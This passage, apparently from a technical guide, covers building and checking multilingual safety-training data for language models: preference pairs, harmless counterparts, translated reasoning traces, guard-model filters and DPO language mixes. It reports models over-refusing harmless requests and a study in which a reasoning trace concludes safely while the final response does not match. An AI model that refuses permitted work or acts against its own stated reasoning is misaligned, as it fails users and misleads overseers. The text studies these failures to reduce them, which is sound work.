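A model trained on preference pairs can learn any difference between the two responses, including unintended ones. The RefusEU pairs keep unintended differences fairly small because the refusals come from Llama-3.1-70B and the harmful answers come from a version of the same model with its refusal behavior removed. The two models share most of their vocabulary and habits, so the responses differ mainly in whether they comply.

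Krasnodębska and colleagues kept a preference pair only if two guard models both labelled the refusal as safe and at least one labelled the other response as unsafe. The stricter rule for the refusal makes sense because the model learns to produce that text.

Aakanksha and colleagues built preference pairs by having Command R+ and the 35-billion-parameter Aya 23 each answer every harmful prompt, then having GPT-4 choose the better response. This method doesn't guarantee that one response is safe and the other harmful. If both models refuse, the pair only trains a preference for one refusal over another. The chosen response is still harmful when both comply, and supervised fine-tuning on it would train the model to answer harmful prompts. GPT-4 also judged the trained models, so part of the measured improvement in safety could come from a closer match to the kinds of responses GPT-4 chooses.

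For MSafeTemp, Neuwinger and colleagues built the preference pairs from the model's own responses, after fine-tuning it on Gemma's. The fine-tuned model answered each harmful prompt three times, and a judge model labelled the answers. A prompt produced a pair only if the model had both refused and complied. For harmless prompts, the preferred response was a helpful answer and the rejected one was a refusal. If the model hadn't refused on its own, the researchers instructed it to write a refusal.

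Using the model's own mistakes helps because the DPO loss depends on ratios of probabilities. Reducing the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten million lowers the loss as much as reducing it from one in two to one in twenty, but only the second change makes a difference to users. The trained model may never write the harmful answers that another model produces, and training on them can then lower the loss without improving behaviour much. The forced refusals in the harmless pairs have the same weakness.

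| | RefusEU | Aya | MSafeTemp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response to a harmful prompt | Refusal by Llama-3.1-70B | The one GPT-4 prefers | The model's own refusal |
| Worse response | Harmful answer by an altered version of Llama | The other one | The model's own harmful answer |
| Do the two differ in safety? | Yes, according to guard models | Not always | Yes, according to a model judge |
| Pairs for harmless requests | None | General requests | 91% of all pairs |

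Most harmful prompts in MSafeTemp produced no preference pairs, because the fine-tuned Apertus-8B never complied with them. Only 5,088 of the 58,272 pairs are about harmful requests. The preference stage therefore mostly trains the model to stop refusing harmless requests, and over-refusal fell afterwards (see "Testing whether the training worked").

This method requires a model that can write both a good refusal and a good answer in the language. In Yoruba or Amharic, a weak model's better response might still be full of errors, and DPO would train the model to prefer it because the other response is worse. RefusEU's approach suits such a model better if a larger model writes the language well.

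### Harmless counterparts from the same template

A harmful prompt from earlier asks for a message "encouraging students to join in the harassment or bullying of a classmate". Suppose a dataset has hundreds of prompts like this, each with a refusal, and no harmless prompts. A model trained on it may well refuse to write a message encouraging students to join in a birthday surprise for a classmate, because the phrase "a message encouraging students to join in" predicted a refusal in training as reliably as the word "bullying" did.

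The risk is probably greater in a low-resource language. A model that has barely learned the Yoruba word for bullying may still recognise the common words around it, and has little else to base its response on. Template data adds to the problem because up to 15 harmful prompts per seed and language have nearly the same framing.

MSafeTemp deals with this by putting safe terms into the same templates. Neuwinger and colleagues divide the resulting prompts into "direct" ones, which a model can answer fully, and "bounded" ones, which have a legitimate purpose but require the model to leave something out of its answer. An invented template shows the difference: "Write a message that gets ⟨people⟩ to send me their ⟨information⟩."

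| People | Information | Type | Response to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners | Bank passwords | Harmful | A refusal |
| My new pupils | Favourite books | Direct | The message |
| Staff in an approved security exercise | Passwords | Bounded | Advice on running the exercise and the warning signs to teach, without a message ready to send |

Safe terms are much harder to find than harmful ones. In the training track, a judge rejected 48% of the harmless candidates but only about 1% of the harmful prompts. In the HarmBench track, which is only for testing, about three-quarters of the rejected harmless candidates were still unsafe. One likely reason is that templates must imply harm even with their slots empty, which makes harmful versions easier to produce and harmless ones harder. This requirement may also explain why native speakers disagreed with so many of the "harmless" labels (see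 "Checking the data before training").

About nine in ten of the accepted counterparts are direct. Neuwinger and colleagues measure over-refusal only on these, because refusing a bounded prompt isn't clearly a mistake. The bounded prompts are for training, with answers that help but leave out the risky detail.

Many template prompts are long and elaborate, but even with these counterparts, nearly all the short ones, such as "Write..." or "Explain..." followed by a single task, were harmful. A model could have learned to refuse short instructions, which would have made it useless for everyday work. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore had Gemma turn short harmful prompts into harmless requests with the same framing, keeping sensitive words where they sounded natural. They translated some of these requests into the training languages and added answers.

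The table gives the resulting mix for supervised fine-tuning. The share is each group's weight in training, which differs from its share of the examples.

| Type of example | Number | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with refusals | 207,792 | 10.5% |
| Harmless prompts with answers, except the next two groups | 165,208 | 12.5% |
| Bounded prompts with partial answers | 10,713 | 0.5% |
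| Short harmless requests with answers | 25,103 | 3.0% |
| General instructions with answers | 1,851,189 | 73.5% |

The harmless safety examples together have a weight of 16%, compared with 10.5% for the refusals. RefusEU has no harmless prompts, so a developer who uses it should add some. Translated general instructions may not be enough, since few of them resemble harmful requests.

The bounded answers resemble the boundary refusals that Zhang and colleagues blame for their unsafe student models, since both discuss a sensitive subject and leave out the dangerous part. But boundary refusals made up a third of the distillation data, which included no general instructions. Bounded answers have a weight of 0.5% in MSafeTemp and respond to prompts with a legitimate purpose, so a model is less likely to learn from them to answer harmful requests at length. Even so, a developer training a model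 as small as Gemma-2-2B could reasonably start without bounded answers.

### The language of safety reasoning

Reasoning models write out a series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Their safety data can therefore include a trace with the steps for deciding whether a request is harmful and which rule applies. If the original trace is in English, the developer has to decide whether to translate it along with the prompt.

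*Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* reports a five-week project in early 2026 in which Al Sahili tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in the user's language. GPT-4o mini translated the training data, STAR-1, which has about 1,000 English safety examples with reasoning traces. The table gives the average share of safe responses in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi on two tests, StrongREJECT and JBB, as judged by Llama 3.

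| Training data | StrongREJECT (%) | JBB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 57.0 |
| English only | 66.0 | 75.4 |
| Translated prompts, English traces | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Translated prompts and traces | 82.6 | 84.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement over English-only training comes from translating the prompts. Translating the traces as well added 2.1 points on one test and 1.0 on the other. Al Sahili concludes that translating the traces matters, and the ranking is the same on both tests. But another training run could easily reverse differences that small, and the Hindi results didn't always follow the overall ranking.

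The model trained with translated traces often did better than the English-only model even on English prompts. Al Sahili suggests that it had learned a more general safety procedure. A simpler possibility is that the translations gave it more training examples. The reported scores cover only safety, so a model that refused everything would score very well.

Lemofouet and colleagues describe two guard models from 2025 that write out their reasoning. MrGuard improved average F1 by more than 15% across eight languages. ConsistentGuard, trained on only 1,000 examples with a step that aligns its reasoning across languages, outperformed larger classifiers. Both results support including reasoning in the training data, but neither isolates the effect of the language in which the reasoning is written.

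*ACTR* (2026), a study of reasoning models in several languages, reports that a model can reach a safe conclusion in its reasoning trace and then give a final response that doesn't match it. Checking only the traces would miss such failures, so developers also need to check the stored responses.

Translated traces are a reasonable default for a model that already reasons in the user's language, provided that good translation software exists for that language. None of Al Sahili's five languages is low-resource by the Common Crawl thresholds. In Khmer or Yoruba, translated traces could be the worse choice, because a trace is usually much longer than the refusal that follows it, which leaves many more places where weak translation software could get the reasoning wrong.

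## Checking the data before training

By this stage a developer may have tens of thousands of prompts and responses in a language that nobody on the team can read. Software can check all of them, but native speakers can usually read only a few hundred. Projects therefore start with the cheapest automatic filters and, if the budget allows, finish by having people read a sample. Every filter misses some bad examples and removes some good ones, and it often makes more mistakes on some kinds of prompt than on others.

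### Format and language

The simplest checks confirm that a translation exists and is in the right language. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) used GPT-5-mini to translate seven English test sets, four of which consist of safety prompts, into 11 languages. The same checks would work on training data.

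In two of the seven sets, 978 of 6,820 translations failed a format check, for example because part of a conversation was missing. The team translated the failures again from the English, with stricter instructions, until only four still failed. Deleting all 978 would have removed 14% of those translations.

A language identification program then flagged 274 translations, 1.2% of the total, that were still in English. Most came from a set of short questions. If used for training, such examples would add more English text labeled as another language.

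Krasnodębska and colleagues used a similar program, fastText, to screen both the prompts and the responses in RefusEU. It gives each text a single language label, so the Slovak refusal with a Czech verb would probably pass. It also doesn't check meaning, so it would accept the earlier Swahili prompt that had "persuade" in place of "frighten".

### Translation-quality scores

Some programs compare a translation with its source text and estimate how a person would rate it. One such program, CometKiwi, gave the translations by Al Sahili and colleagues an average score of 0.84. The averages for each language ranged from 0.81 for Arabic to 0.86 for Bengali, but scores aren't comparable between languages, so the Bengali translations weren't necessarily better. A single cut-off for all languages could discard more Arabic than Bengali even if the translations were equally good. It is safer to rank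 the translations within each language and inspect the lowest.

A language model can also score translations against written criteria. Paul and colleagues used five criteria, whose initials form the name FAITH. The judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from NVIDIA, scores each translation from 1 to 5 on each criterion. The last column of the table gives an example of a fault in safety data that each score should reveal.

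| Score | What the judge rates | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Grammar and natural reading | A clumsy refusal |
| Accuracy | Preservation of meaning | A threat that has become a polite request |
| Idiomaticity | Phrases that suit the language and culture | A slang word taken literally |
| Terminology | Specialised terms | The wrong name for a criminal offence |
| Handling of format | Punctuation, code and other fixed elements | A damaged web address |

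Paul and colleagues kept a translation only if it scored 5 on every criterion. But the judge was supposed to give a 0 when a criterion didn't apply, such as terminology in a text with no specialised terms. Unless the filter made an exception for zeros, it would have removed perfect translations of simple, everyday prompts.

*CultureGuard* uses the same five scores with a cut-off of 3.5, because the team wanted to discard as little as possible. If the cut-off applies to the average, a translation with a 1 for accuracy and a 5 for everything else scores 4.2 and passes. The team accepted small changes in meaning as long as the safety label stayed correct, and relied on a separate filter to check the labels.

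After FAITH, Paul and colleagues applied a second filter to check that the translated response still fitted the translated prompt. It scores helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The filter would need changes before use on safety data, because the top score for helpfulness requires a response that fully addresses the request, which a refusal doesn't do.

### Half the data, about the same results

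Paul and colleagues tested whether filtering helps by training their Hindi model on filtered and unfiltered translations, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Filtering cut the hybrid version of the data from 200,000 to 100,000 examples at each stage. It cut Google's version to 90,000 for fine-tuning and 80,000 for DPO. All the models also trained on the full English data.

| Hindi data | Open questions (1–5) | Maths (%) | Following instructions (%) | Conversation (1–10) |
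|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, filtered | 4.37 | 43.44 | 55.51 | 4.97 |
| Hybrid, unfiltered | 4.39 | 44.28 | 57.10 | 4.51 |
| Google, filtered | 4.37 | 43.44 | 55.67 | 4.62 |
| Google, unfiltered | 4.24 | 43.59 | 58.84 | 5.01 |

Discarding about half the data left performance roughly unchanged. The unfiltered data did slightly better in six of the eight comparisons, and the largest difference on instructions, about 27 of 848 prompts, also favoured it. The conversation scores moved in opposite directions for the two translators, which suggests noise, since that test had only 40 prompts.

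Filtering therefore saved training time, but this doesn't show that data quality matters more than quantity. Paul and colleagues didn't train on a random half of the data, which might have worked just as well. They had already found that the benefit of adding Hindi examples levelled off at around 60,000, so both the filtered and unfiltered sets may have contained more than the model could use.

The experiment also didn't test safety. A clumsily translated maths problem still gives the model some practice in Hindi, but a label flip can teach it to refuse a harmless request. Higher translation scores don't guarantee a safer model (see "Limits set by the model being trained").

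Filtering may have removed a larger share of the safety data than of the rest. The judge rejected 55% to 60% of Google's translations, compared with 50% of the hybrid version, and Google translated all the unsafe examples in both versions. Anyone who filters a mixed dataset this way should count the refusals that remain.

### Translating back and comparing labels

The separate filter in *CultureGuard* looks for label flips. After translating an English text into, say, Hindi, the team did the following:

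1. They translated the Hindi back into English.
2. A guard model labelled both the original English text and the back-translation as safe or unsafe.
3. They kept the example only if the two labels matched.

This check would probably catch the faulty Swahili prompt. The original is a request for a message to frighten a roommate, which the guard should label unsafe. The back-translation is a request for a message to persuade the roommate, which the guard should label safe. Because the labels differ, the example would be dropped.

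The filter's main advantage is that the guard model only has to work in English. This matters because the earlier NVIDIA model the team used had an average F1 of just 64.22 on the project's multilingual tests. The filter and the lenient FAITH cut-off together account for the 1.05-point gain mentioned earlier.

Back-translation can hide an error, however. In "Where can I sell a hot phone?", "hot" means stolen. A literal translation asks where to sell a phone that is warm to the touch, which is a harmless question. Translating that literally back into English restores the original wording, so the back-translation gets the same label as the original, and the dataset keeps a harmless question labelled "harmful". The softened Tamil insults that Ge and colleagues studied may be another case.

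An English classifier also can't detect a meaning that exists only in the other language. Suppose a harmless English prompt mentions an ethnic group by its ordinary name, and the translator picks a word that local people use as a slur. The back-translation restores the ordinary name, so the slur enters the training data as harmless text. The check can also remove good examples. *Passdeutsche*, a German insult for naturalised citizens, back-translates to "passport Germans", which an English guard model may classify as harmless. The check would then remove a harmful prompt that was correctly labelled.

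Another limit is that the filter tests only whether the label changed, not whether it was right. If the guard model wrongly labels a question about getting into a sister's email account as safe the first time, it will probably do so the second time too.

*CultureGuard* acknowledges another weakness: an error in the back-translation also removes a good example. Such errors should be more common in low-resource languages. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) give an idea of the scale in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. GPT-4o labelled models' answers in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole as harmful or not, then labelled English translations of them. The two labels agreed for between 72.4% and 94.7% of answers, depending on the set. For Igbo and Swahili, GPT-4o also labelled translations from a second program, and all three labels agreed for only 60.3%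 to 85.5% of answers.

At the bottom of that range, translating a text into English changed its label more than a quarter of the time. The comparison doesn't show which label was right, and prompts are usually shorter and clearer than answers from a model that handles the language poorly. Even so, a back-translation filter for Igbo could discard a large part of a good dataset.

Back-translating with a different system should help with repaired errors, because a different system is less likely to reverse the first one's mistakes. Al Sahili and colleagues translated with GPT-5-mini and back-translated with NLLB. This wouldn't help with the "hot phone" example, since any literal back-translation would restore the slang.

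### Agreement between guard models

A developer can also have guard models label the text directly in the target language. For RefusEU, Krasnodębska and colleagues kept a prompt only if both Llama-Guard-3-8B and PolyGuard-Qwen labelled it unsafe. They chose this pair partly because the two disagreed noticeably, which makes sense because a second model adds little to the check if it nearly always gives the same label as the first.

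Three candidate guard models gave identical labels more than 90% of the time. This sounds better than it is, because nearly all the prompts were meant to be unsafe. Two programs that each label 95% of prompts unsafe at random will agree on

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

or 90.5% of them. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

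which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With 92% observed agreement in this example, κ is only 0.16.

A second guard model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each model wrongly labels 10% of harmless prompts as unsafe, both will mislabel the same 1% of harmless prompts when their mistakes are independent, but up to 10% when their mistakes overlap. Overlap may be more common in languages that both models handle poorly. PolyGuard's training data includes Polish and Czech but not Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian or Latvian, so its labels are probably less reliable in those four languages.

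The jury in *CultureGuard* is also less independent than its size suggests, because its four models come from only two families, Llama and Qwen. One of the four is the guard model that later compares the back-translations, so a mistake it makes in the jury can recur in the next filter.

A response labeled "safe" may not be a good refusal. Nawal and colleagues had a model classify harmless answers from four small models to harmful requests in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. Another 51.5% cited language difficulties or were unusable, for example because they were incoherent. A guard model can correctly label all of these as safe, so developers who generate refusals with a weak model also need to check that the responses actually refuse.

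### How reliable model judges are

A general language model can follow instructions that a guard model can't, such as checking whether a translation has softened a threat. Al Sahili and colleagues tested the reliability of one such model, Gemma-3-12B, by having it label 1,213 safety prompts as harmful or harmless in English and in each translation, without seeing the other versions. Its labels matched the original ones on only 88.7% of the English prompts, and on between 85.2% (Turkish) and 88.4% (Spanish) of the translations.

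The judge is wrong on about 11% of the English prompts, and translation adds at most 3.5 percentage points to its error rate. The increase is a rough sign of how many labels translation changed, although the judge may also just be worse at Turkish. A developer who deleted every example on which this judge disagreed with the label would lose that 11% of the English prompts even if every label was correct.

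The judge gave the English prompt and its translation the same label for 99.2% of the prompts in StrongREJECT, whose requests are plainly harmful. Agreement was about 90% in two sets built around borderline cases. Judges are therefore least dependable on harmless counterparts, which are designed to be borderline.

When the same judge was given each translation alongside its source, it rated 99.6% of translations as preserving the intent or, for maths problems, the content. But when it labelled the two versions separately, 6.7% of the prompts it had labelled harmful in English were labelled harmless in translation. Some of that 6.7% is noise, but Al Sahili and colleagues also note that judges tend to be lenient when they rate translations. Access to the English may also influence the rating, so separate labelling is the more demanding test.

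Neuwinger and colleagues describe two failures from early versions of MSafeTemp. One judge model sometimes concluded in its reasoning that a prompt was harmful, as intended, but then gave the opposite verdict, which caused most of the rejections at that stage. They fixed this by having the model answer a yes-or-no question for each criterion and using a program to combine the answers. They also removed a grammar-checking model because most of the German it flagged was correct and it sometimes introduced new mistakes. A model that fails at this task in German is unlikely to do better in a low-resource language such as Yoruba.

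In large languages, model judges' scores can be reasonably close to people's. Nawal and colleagues had a native speaker score 400 responses in each of English, Chinese and Hindi on a five-point harm scale. GPT-4o gave exactly the same score 85%, 81% and 78% of the time, respectively. Weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was between 0.72 and 0.75 in all three languages, with no drop outside English. They did not make this comparison for the four lower-resource languages. "Testing whether the training worked" covers the further problems with scoring a trained model's answers.

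Many classifiers also output a confidence score, and a developer may keep only the examples that score above some threshold. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, found that a threshold set in English doesn't work as well in other languages. They tested 25 models that choose between fixed options, in 14 languages and on 17 kinds of task, including content safety. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil. The models' accuracy fell in these languages, but their confidence fell only about half as much.

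The threshold can be reset using labelled examples in the target language. Using 50 examples per language raised average accuracy outside English from about 92.5% to 93.7%, and using 200 raised it to 94.7%. Another 300 added only 0.2 points. However, the stricter threshold accepts fewer answers. In Tamil, the share accepted fell to 60%, compared with 85% in English.

Those labelled examples should come from people. When Du and colleagues compared human and model translations of the same test questions, the models scored higher on the model translations in all 23 comparisons. A filter that looks reliable on machine-translated Swahili may do much worse on Swahili that a person wrote.

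### What human reviewers found

The researcher who checked the writing styles in RefusEU for Krasnodębska and colleagues also judged the safety of the same examples, 100 in each language. Nearly all the prompts were dangerous, as intended, and all 1,200 preferred responses were safe refusals. If the researcher would have noticed every fault, then probably fewer than about 0.3% of the refusals in the whole dataset are faulty.

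The reviewer read English machine translations, so the audit has some of the weaknesses of back-translation. It could reveal a response that complied with a harmful request, but not one written in poor Latvian. The paper calls the safety labels absolutely reliable, but an audit by one person who didn't read the original text can't support that claim.

The rejected responses, which are supposed to be harmful, were less consistent. The reviewer judged 974 of the 1,200 dangerous, with counts ranging from 57 out of 100 in German to 96 in Polish. French and Latvian had 63 each, so the problem isn't specific to smaller languages. In one published German example, a supposed police colonel asks how the assistant gave false financial advice. The excerpt from the supposedly harmful response thanks the colonel and says that such matters need careful handling.

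These weak pairs exist because only one guard model had to label the rejected response unsafe. They probably do little damage, because refusing is still the right response to a dangerous prompt. But they give the model less practice in avoiding harmful answers, especially in German.

To check the labels in MSafeTemp, Neuwinger and colleagues recruited native or fluent speakers of the language. The participants were unpaid and had professional experience in AI safety or content moderation. Each saw 20 prompts labelled harmful and 20 labelled harmless, and said whether each label was correct. The study produced 600 judgments on 440 prompts.

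| Label in the dataset | Correct | Incorrect | Unsure | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 91.0% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Harmless | 65.3% | 19.0% | 12.3% | 3.3% |

Raters endorsed only 65% of the "harmless" labels. They called 19% wrong and were unsure about many of the others. Some thought that a fictional or softened version of a harmful request was still harmful. Some of the labels they didn't endorse therefore reflect different ideas of harm, while others are errors that the model judge missed, even though it had already rejected nearly half of the harmless candidates.

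The results also varied between raters. English and German speakers accepted 79 of 80 labels in each language, while the one Croatian rater accepted 24 of 40. Two people rated the same 40 Ukrainian prompts and agreed on 27, with a kappa of exactly 0. Given the totals, this means one accepted all 40 labels and the other only 27. If the first had been the only Ukrainian rater, every label would have appeared correct.

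Neuwinger and colleagues prepared review forms in 60 languages but received responses for only 11. Ten were European languages or dialects, including English, Swiss German and Bosnian, and the other was Simplified Chinese. Nobody reviewed the Amharic, Swahili or Yoruba data, where the generator and the judge are probably weakest.

### How many wrong labels a filter leaves

To see how these error rates affect a dataset, suppose a developer has 10,000 translated prompts, and translation has flipped the true status of 3% of them. A filter catches 80% of the flipped prompts but also wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. Both error rates are close to those of the judge that Al Sahili and colleagues tested, if its largest drop after translation reflects real flips.

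- Flips left: 300 × 0.2 = 60
- Good prompts left: 9,700 × 0.9 = 8,730
- Prompts left in total: 8,790

The filter cuts the share of flipped labels from 3% to 0.7%. It removes 1,210 prompts, but 970 of them, or four in five, were correctly labeled. Losing 970 of the 9,700 good prompts hardly matters if they are a random selection.

The filter's errors may not be random. Suppose that 1,000 of the prompts have local content, with the same 3% of flips, and that the filter relies on an English guard model that doesn't recognise much of that content. The filter makes 60% of its wrong rejections among the local prompts and catches only half of the local flips, yet the totals stay the same.

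| | General prompts | Local prompts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Flips before filtering | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Good prompts wrongly rejected | 388 | 582 | 970 |
| Flips caught | 225 | 15 | 240 |
| After filtering | 8,387 | 403 | 8,790 |
| Flips after filtering | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Share flipped after filtering | 0.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% |

Filtering removed 60% of the dataset's local prompts, and the labels of those that remain are less accurate than before. A developer who looks only at the last column would think the filter had worked. The numbers are invented, but something similar could happen to any dataset whose local prompts pass through an English classifier.

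### A plan for native-speaker review

A simple random sample is a poor way to find this problem. If native speakers read 500 of the 8,790 remaining prompts, they would see about 23 local ones, probably with one flip or none among them. They would see none of the good prompts that the filter threw away. It is better to sample each group separately and include the rejected prompts. With the numbers above, 500 prompts could be divided like this:

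| Group | Prompts in group | Prompts to review | What reviewers would find on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, general | 8,387 | 200 | 1 flip |
| Kept, local | 403 | 150 | 5 or 6 flips |
| Rejected, general | 613 | 50 | 32 good prompts |
| Rejected, local | 597 | 100 | 97 good prompts |

The last row would expose the faulty filter almost immediately. To estimate the share of flips in the whole dataset, the developer has to weight the groups by their real size. If g is the share of flips among the general prompts kept and l the share among the local ones, the overall share is

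(8,387 × g + 403 × l) / 8,790

The review itself could go as follows:

1. Recruit two native speakers, preferably from the country where people will use the model, and a third to settle disagreements.
2. Show them only the prompt in their own language. They label it harmful, harmless or unsure before seeing the recorded label or the English original, since either could influence them.
3. Mix in 20 prompts with known errors, such as "persuade" in place of "frighten". A reviewer who misses most of these is reading too quickly or applying different rules.
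4. Afterwards, show them the recorded label and the English source, and ask what caused each mismatch.

Neuwinger and colleagues limited a session to 40 prompts and about half an hour, partly because the material is unpleasant. At that pace, 520 prompts take each reviewer 13 sessions, or about six and a half hours. Most projects that can find reviewers can spare that time. If only one reviewer is available, the known errors matter even more, because there is no second opinion to show whether that reviewer is accepting everything.

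The developer should use the results to change the filter as well as the sample. If most of the rejected local prompts turn out to be good, the developer should stop filtering local prompts automatically and have the reviewers read all 1,000, which would take each of them twelve and a half hours. If one prompt contains a mistranslated word, the developer has reason to search the whole dataset for it. For the responses, the reviewers can start with a list of the most common opening sentences, because correcting one bad opening, such as the Slovak apology, could fix hundreds of examples.

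## Choosing the language mix and the training method

A developer with checked data still has to decide which training method to use, how much of the training should concern safety, and which languages to include. The method affects the other two choices because some methods need much more data in the target language than others.

### What the loss functions reward

For a prompt x with a stored response y, supervised fine-tuning minimises

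loss = −log π(y|x) = −[ log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … ]

Here π is the model in training, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to the whole response. The tokens of the response are y₁, y₂ and so on, and the model predicts each one from the prompt and the tokens before it. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one it gives a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. SFT needs one good response per prompt and does not use bad ones.

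The DPO loss given earlier is easier to follow in a shorter form. Let r(y) be the change in a response's log-probability since training began:

r(y) = log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π₀ is the frozen copy of the model. With σ and β as before, the loss for a better response a and a worse response b is then

loss = −log σ( β [ r(a) − r(b) ] )

At the start, both r(a) and r(b) are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69.

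The loss depends only on the difference between r(a) and r(b), so it can improve even as the model becomes less likely to write the refusal. Suppose training makes a Slovak refusal half as likely as before and a harmful Slovak answer a tenth as likely. The difference is log 5, or 1.61, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.62. The lost probability goes to responses that aren't in the pair, which could include a refusal in English.

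### How much of the data should concern safety

In an early comparison of the two methods, Aakanksha and colleagues (2024) trained their Aya model on 30,000 general examples and the 5,457 safety examples described earlier, so about 15% of the data was for safety. To measure harm, they translated the English prompts in Aya Red-teaming into the other five training languages, so every language had the same test. They measured general quality by how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's on 200 open-ended prompts per language.

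| Training | Reduction in harmful answers | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 56.6% | 67.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 54.7% | 71% |

The two methods were about equally good for safety, and adding DPO made the general answers slightly better. The DPO version also had an extra stage of training, which may explain part of that improvement. These results come from a 2024 model trained on a mix of local and global harms, and training on local harms alone changed the ranking (see "Prompts written by native speakers, and what local content adds"). SFT followed by DPO is still common, and Neuwinger and colleagues used it in 2026 to train their model on MSafeTemp.

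The share of safety data varies widely between projects. It is about 1% in the collection by Baiamonte and colleagues and about 27% by weight in MSafeTemp, counting harmless safety prompts, while RefusEU consists entirely of refusals. Aakanksha and colleagues also prepared a version with only safety examples, but considered it unrealistic because they expected it to damage general ability. Leaving out safety examples is also risky because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's existing refusals (see "Limits set by the model being trained").

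A single percentage for safety data isn't a very useful target, because it counts both refusals and harmless counterparts, which have opposite effects on how often the model refuses. A developer who starts near 15% should at least make sure that harmless counterparts make up a good part of that data.

### English-only and multilingual training

Adding a language usually adds data too, which makes it hard to test which languages to include. Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the most systematic tests, using DPO to train models on four mixes of RefusEU pairs. They started from 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to stop refusing, so any refusals after training came mainly from the new data. They then tested each model on 1,400 harmful prompts per language. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, where "low" means the six languages the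 paper classes as low-resource.

| Training languages | Pairs | 8B, all | 8B, low | 70B, all | 70B, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.38 | 58.99 | 67.93 | 68.69 |
| All 12 ("balanced") | 34,668 | 3.52 | 5.98 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 3.20 | 3.85 | 2.89 | 5.18 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52 | 3.29 | 5.12 | 9.06 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13 | 2.89 | 2.01 | 2.86 |

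Each of the four mixes removes most of the harmful answers. For the 70B model, balanced training was clearly the best. After English-only training, this model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian prompts and 13.5% of the Slovak ones, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after balanced training. English-only training had taught it to refuse nearly everything in English, where only 0.05% of its answers were harmful, but the refusals carried over only partly to the other languages.

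For the 8B model, balanced training was the worst of the four on the RefusEU test. According to the paper's text, balanced training gave the lowest rates for both model sizes, but the paper's table contradicts this. The 8B model also did worse after balanced training than after English-only training on RTP-LX, a separate toxicity test, scoring 2.2% compared with 1.0%.

The balanced set is also twelve times as large as the English one, and the models went through each set three times, so the balanced runs involved twelve times as much training. The 70B model's advantage may come from more languages, more examples or both. Training on 2,889 pairs spread over the 12 languages, about 240 in each, would separate the effect of more languages from that of more examples.

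The balanced set and the one without English are nearly the same size, which makes them easier to compare. Removing English raised the 70B model's average from 0.47% to 2.01% but lowered the 8B model's average. The 70B model's rate rose most in Polish, from 0.6% to 8.3%, which accounts for about two-fifths of its increase. There is no obvious reason why dropping English pairs should hurt Polish so much, and with one run per mix, some of these differences may be due to chance.

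### Safe answers in the wrong language

The 8B model did well after English-only training, but it did not always answer in the language of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of its answers that were in that language.

| Training languages | High-resource average | Low-resource average | French | Slovak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 84.4 | 97.9 | 73.8 |
| All 12 | 66.7 | 70.3 | 22.3 | 62.5 |
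| Six high-resource | 92.4 | 69.3 | 97.4 | 56.1 |
| English only | 87.2 | 47.3 | 95.1 | 23.4 |
| All except English | 76.3 | 69.9 | 77.0 | 66.6 |

After English-only training, more than half of the answers to prompts in low-resource languages were in another language, probably English in most cases. This doesn't show in the overall averages, which are nearly identical for English-only training (68.8%) and balanced training (68.4%) because balanced training did badly in large languages such as French. The 70B model rarely answered in the wrong language, whichever mix it was trained on.

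A refusal in English lowers the attack success rate, but it may not help someone who reads only Slovak, and it can hide a weakness in the model's Slovak answers. The English-only model gave harmful answers to 3.6% of Slovak prompts but answered only 23.4% of them in Slovak. If all the harmful answers were in Slovak, 15.5% of its Slovak answers were harmful.

Training on a language didn't ensure answers in that language. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately. After training on German pairs alone, it answered only 17% of German prompts in German. The DPO loss may explain this. Both responses in each pair are in German, so the loss doesn't reward answering in German, and training can make an English refusal more likely while making both German responses less likely.

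These runs used DPO without first doing SFT on the same refusals. SFT directly raises the probability of the stored German refusal, so it would probably have reduced the problem. Adding ordinary German conversations might also have helped.

The training barely affected general knowledge, since scores on the multiple-choice test Global MMLU changed by less than a point on average. The 8B model's everyday writing suffered more. A model judge scored how well it rephrased sentences, gave opinions and wrote polite requests. In the low-resource languages, the 8B model averaged 1.71 out of 5 for correctness after balanced training and 1.14 after English-only training. These scores may be unreliable because the tables for fluency and correctness contain identical columns, which looks like a copying error. But scores this low would be expected if the model, trained only on refusals, had also started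 to refuse harmless requests. The safety tests didn't measure this.

### Transfer between related languages

Each single-language run used 2,889 pairs, so dataset size doesn't affect the comparison between languages. Averaged over all 12 test languages, the 8B model's attack success rate was 2.5% after training on English, 3.5% on French, 15.1% on Lithuanian and 20.8% on Latvian. The next table compares three sources of training data for seven of the test languages.

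| Tested language | Trained on the same language | Trained on a close relative | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
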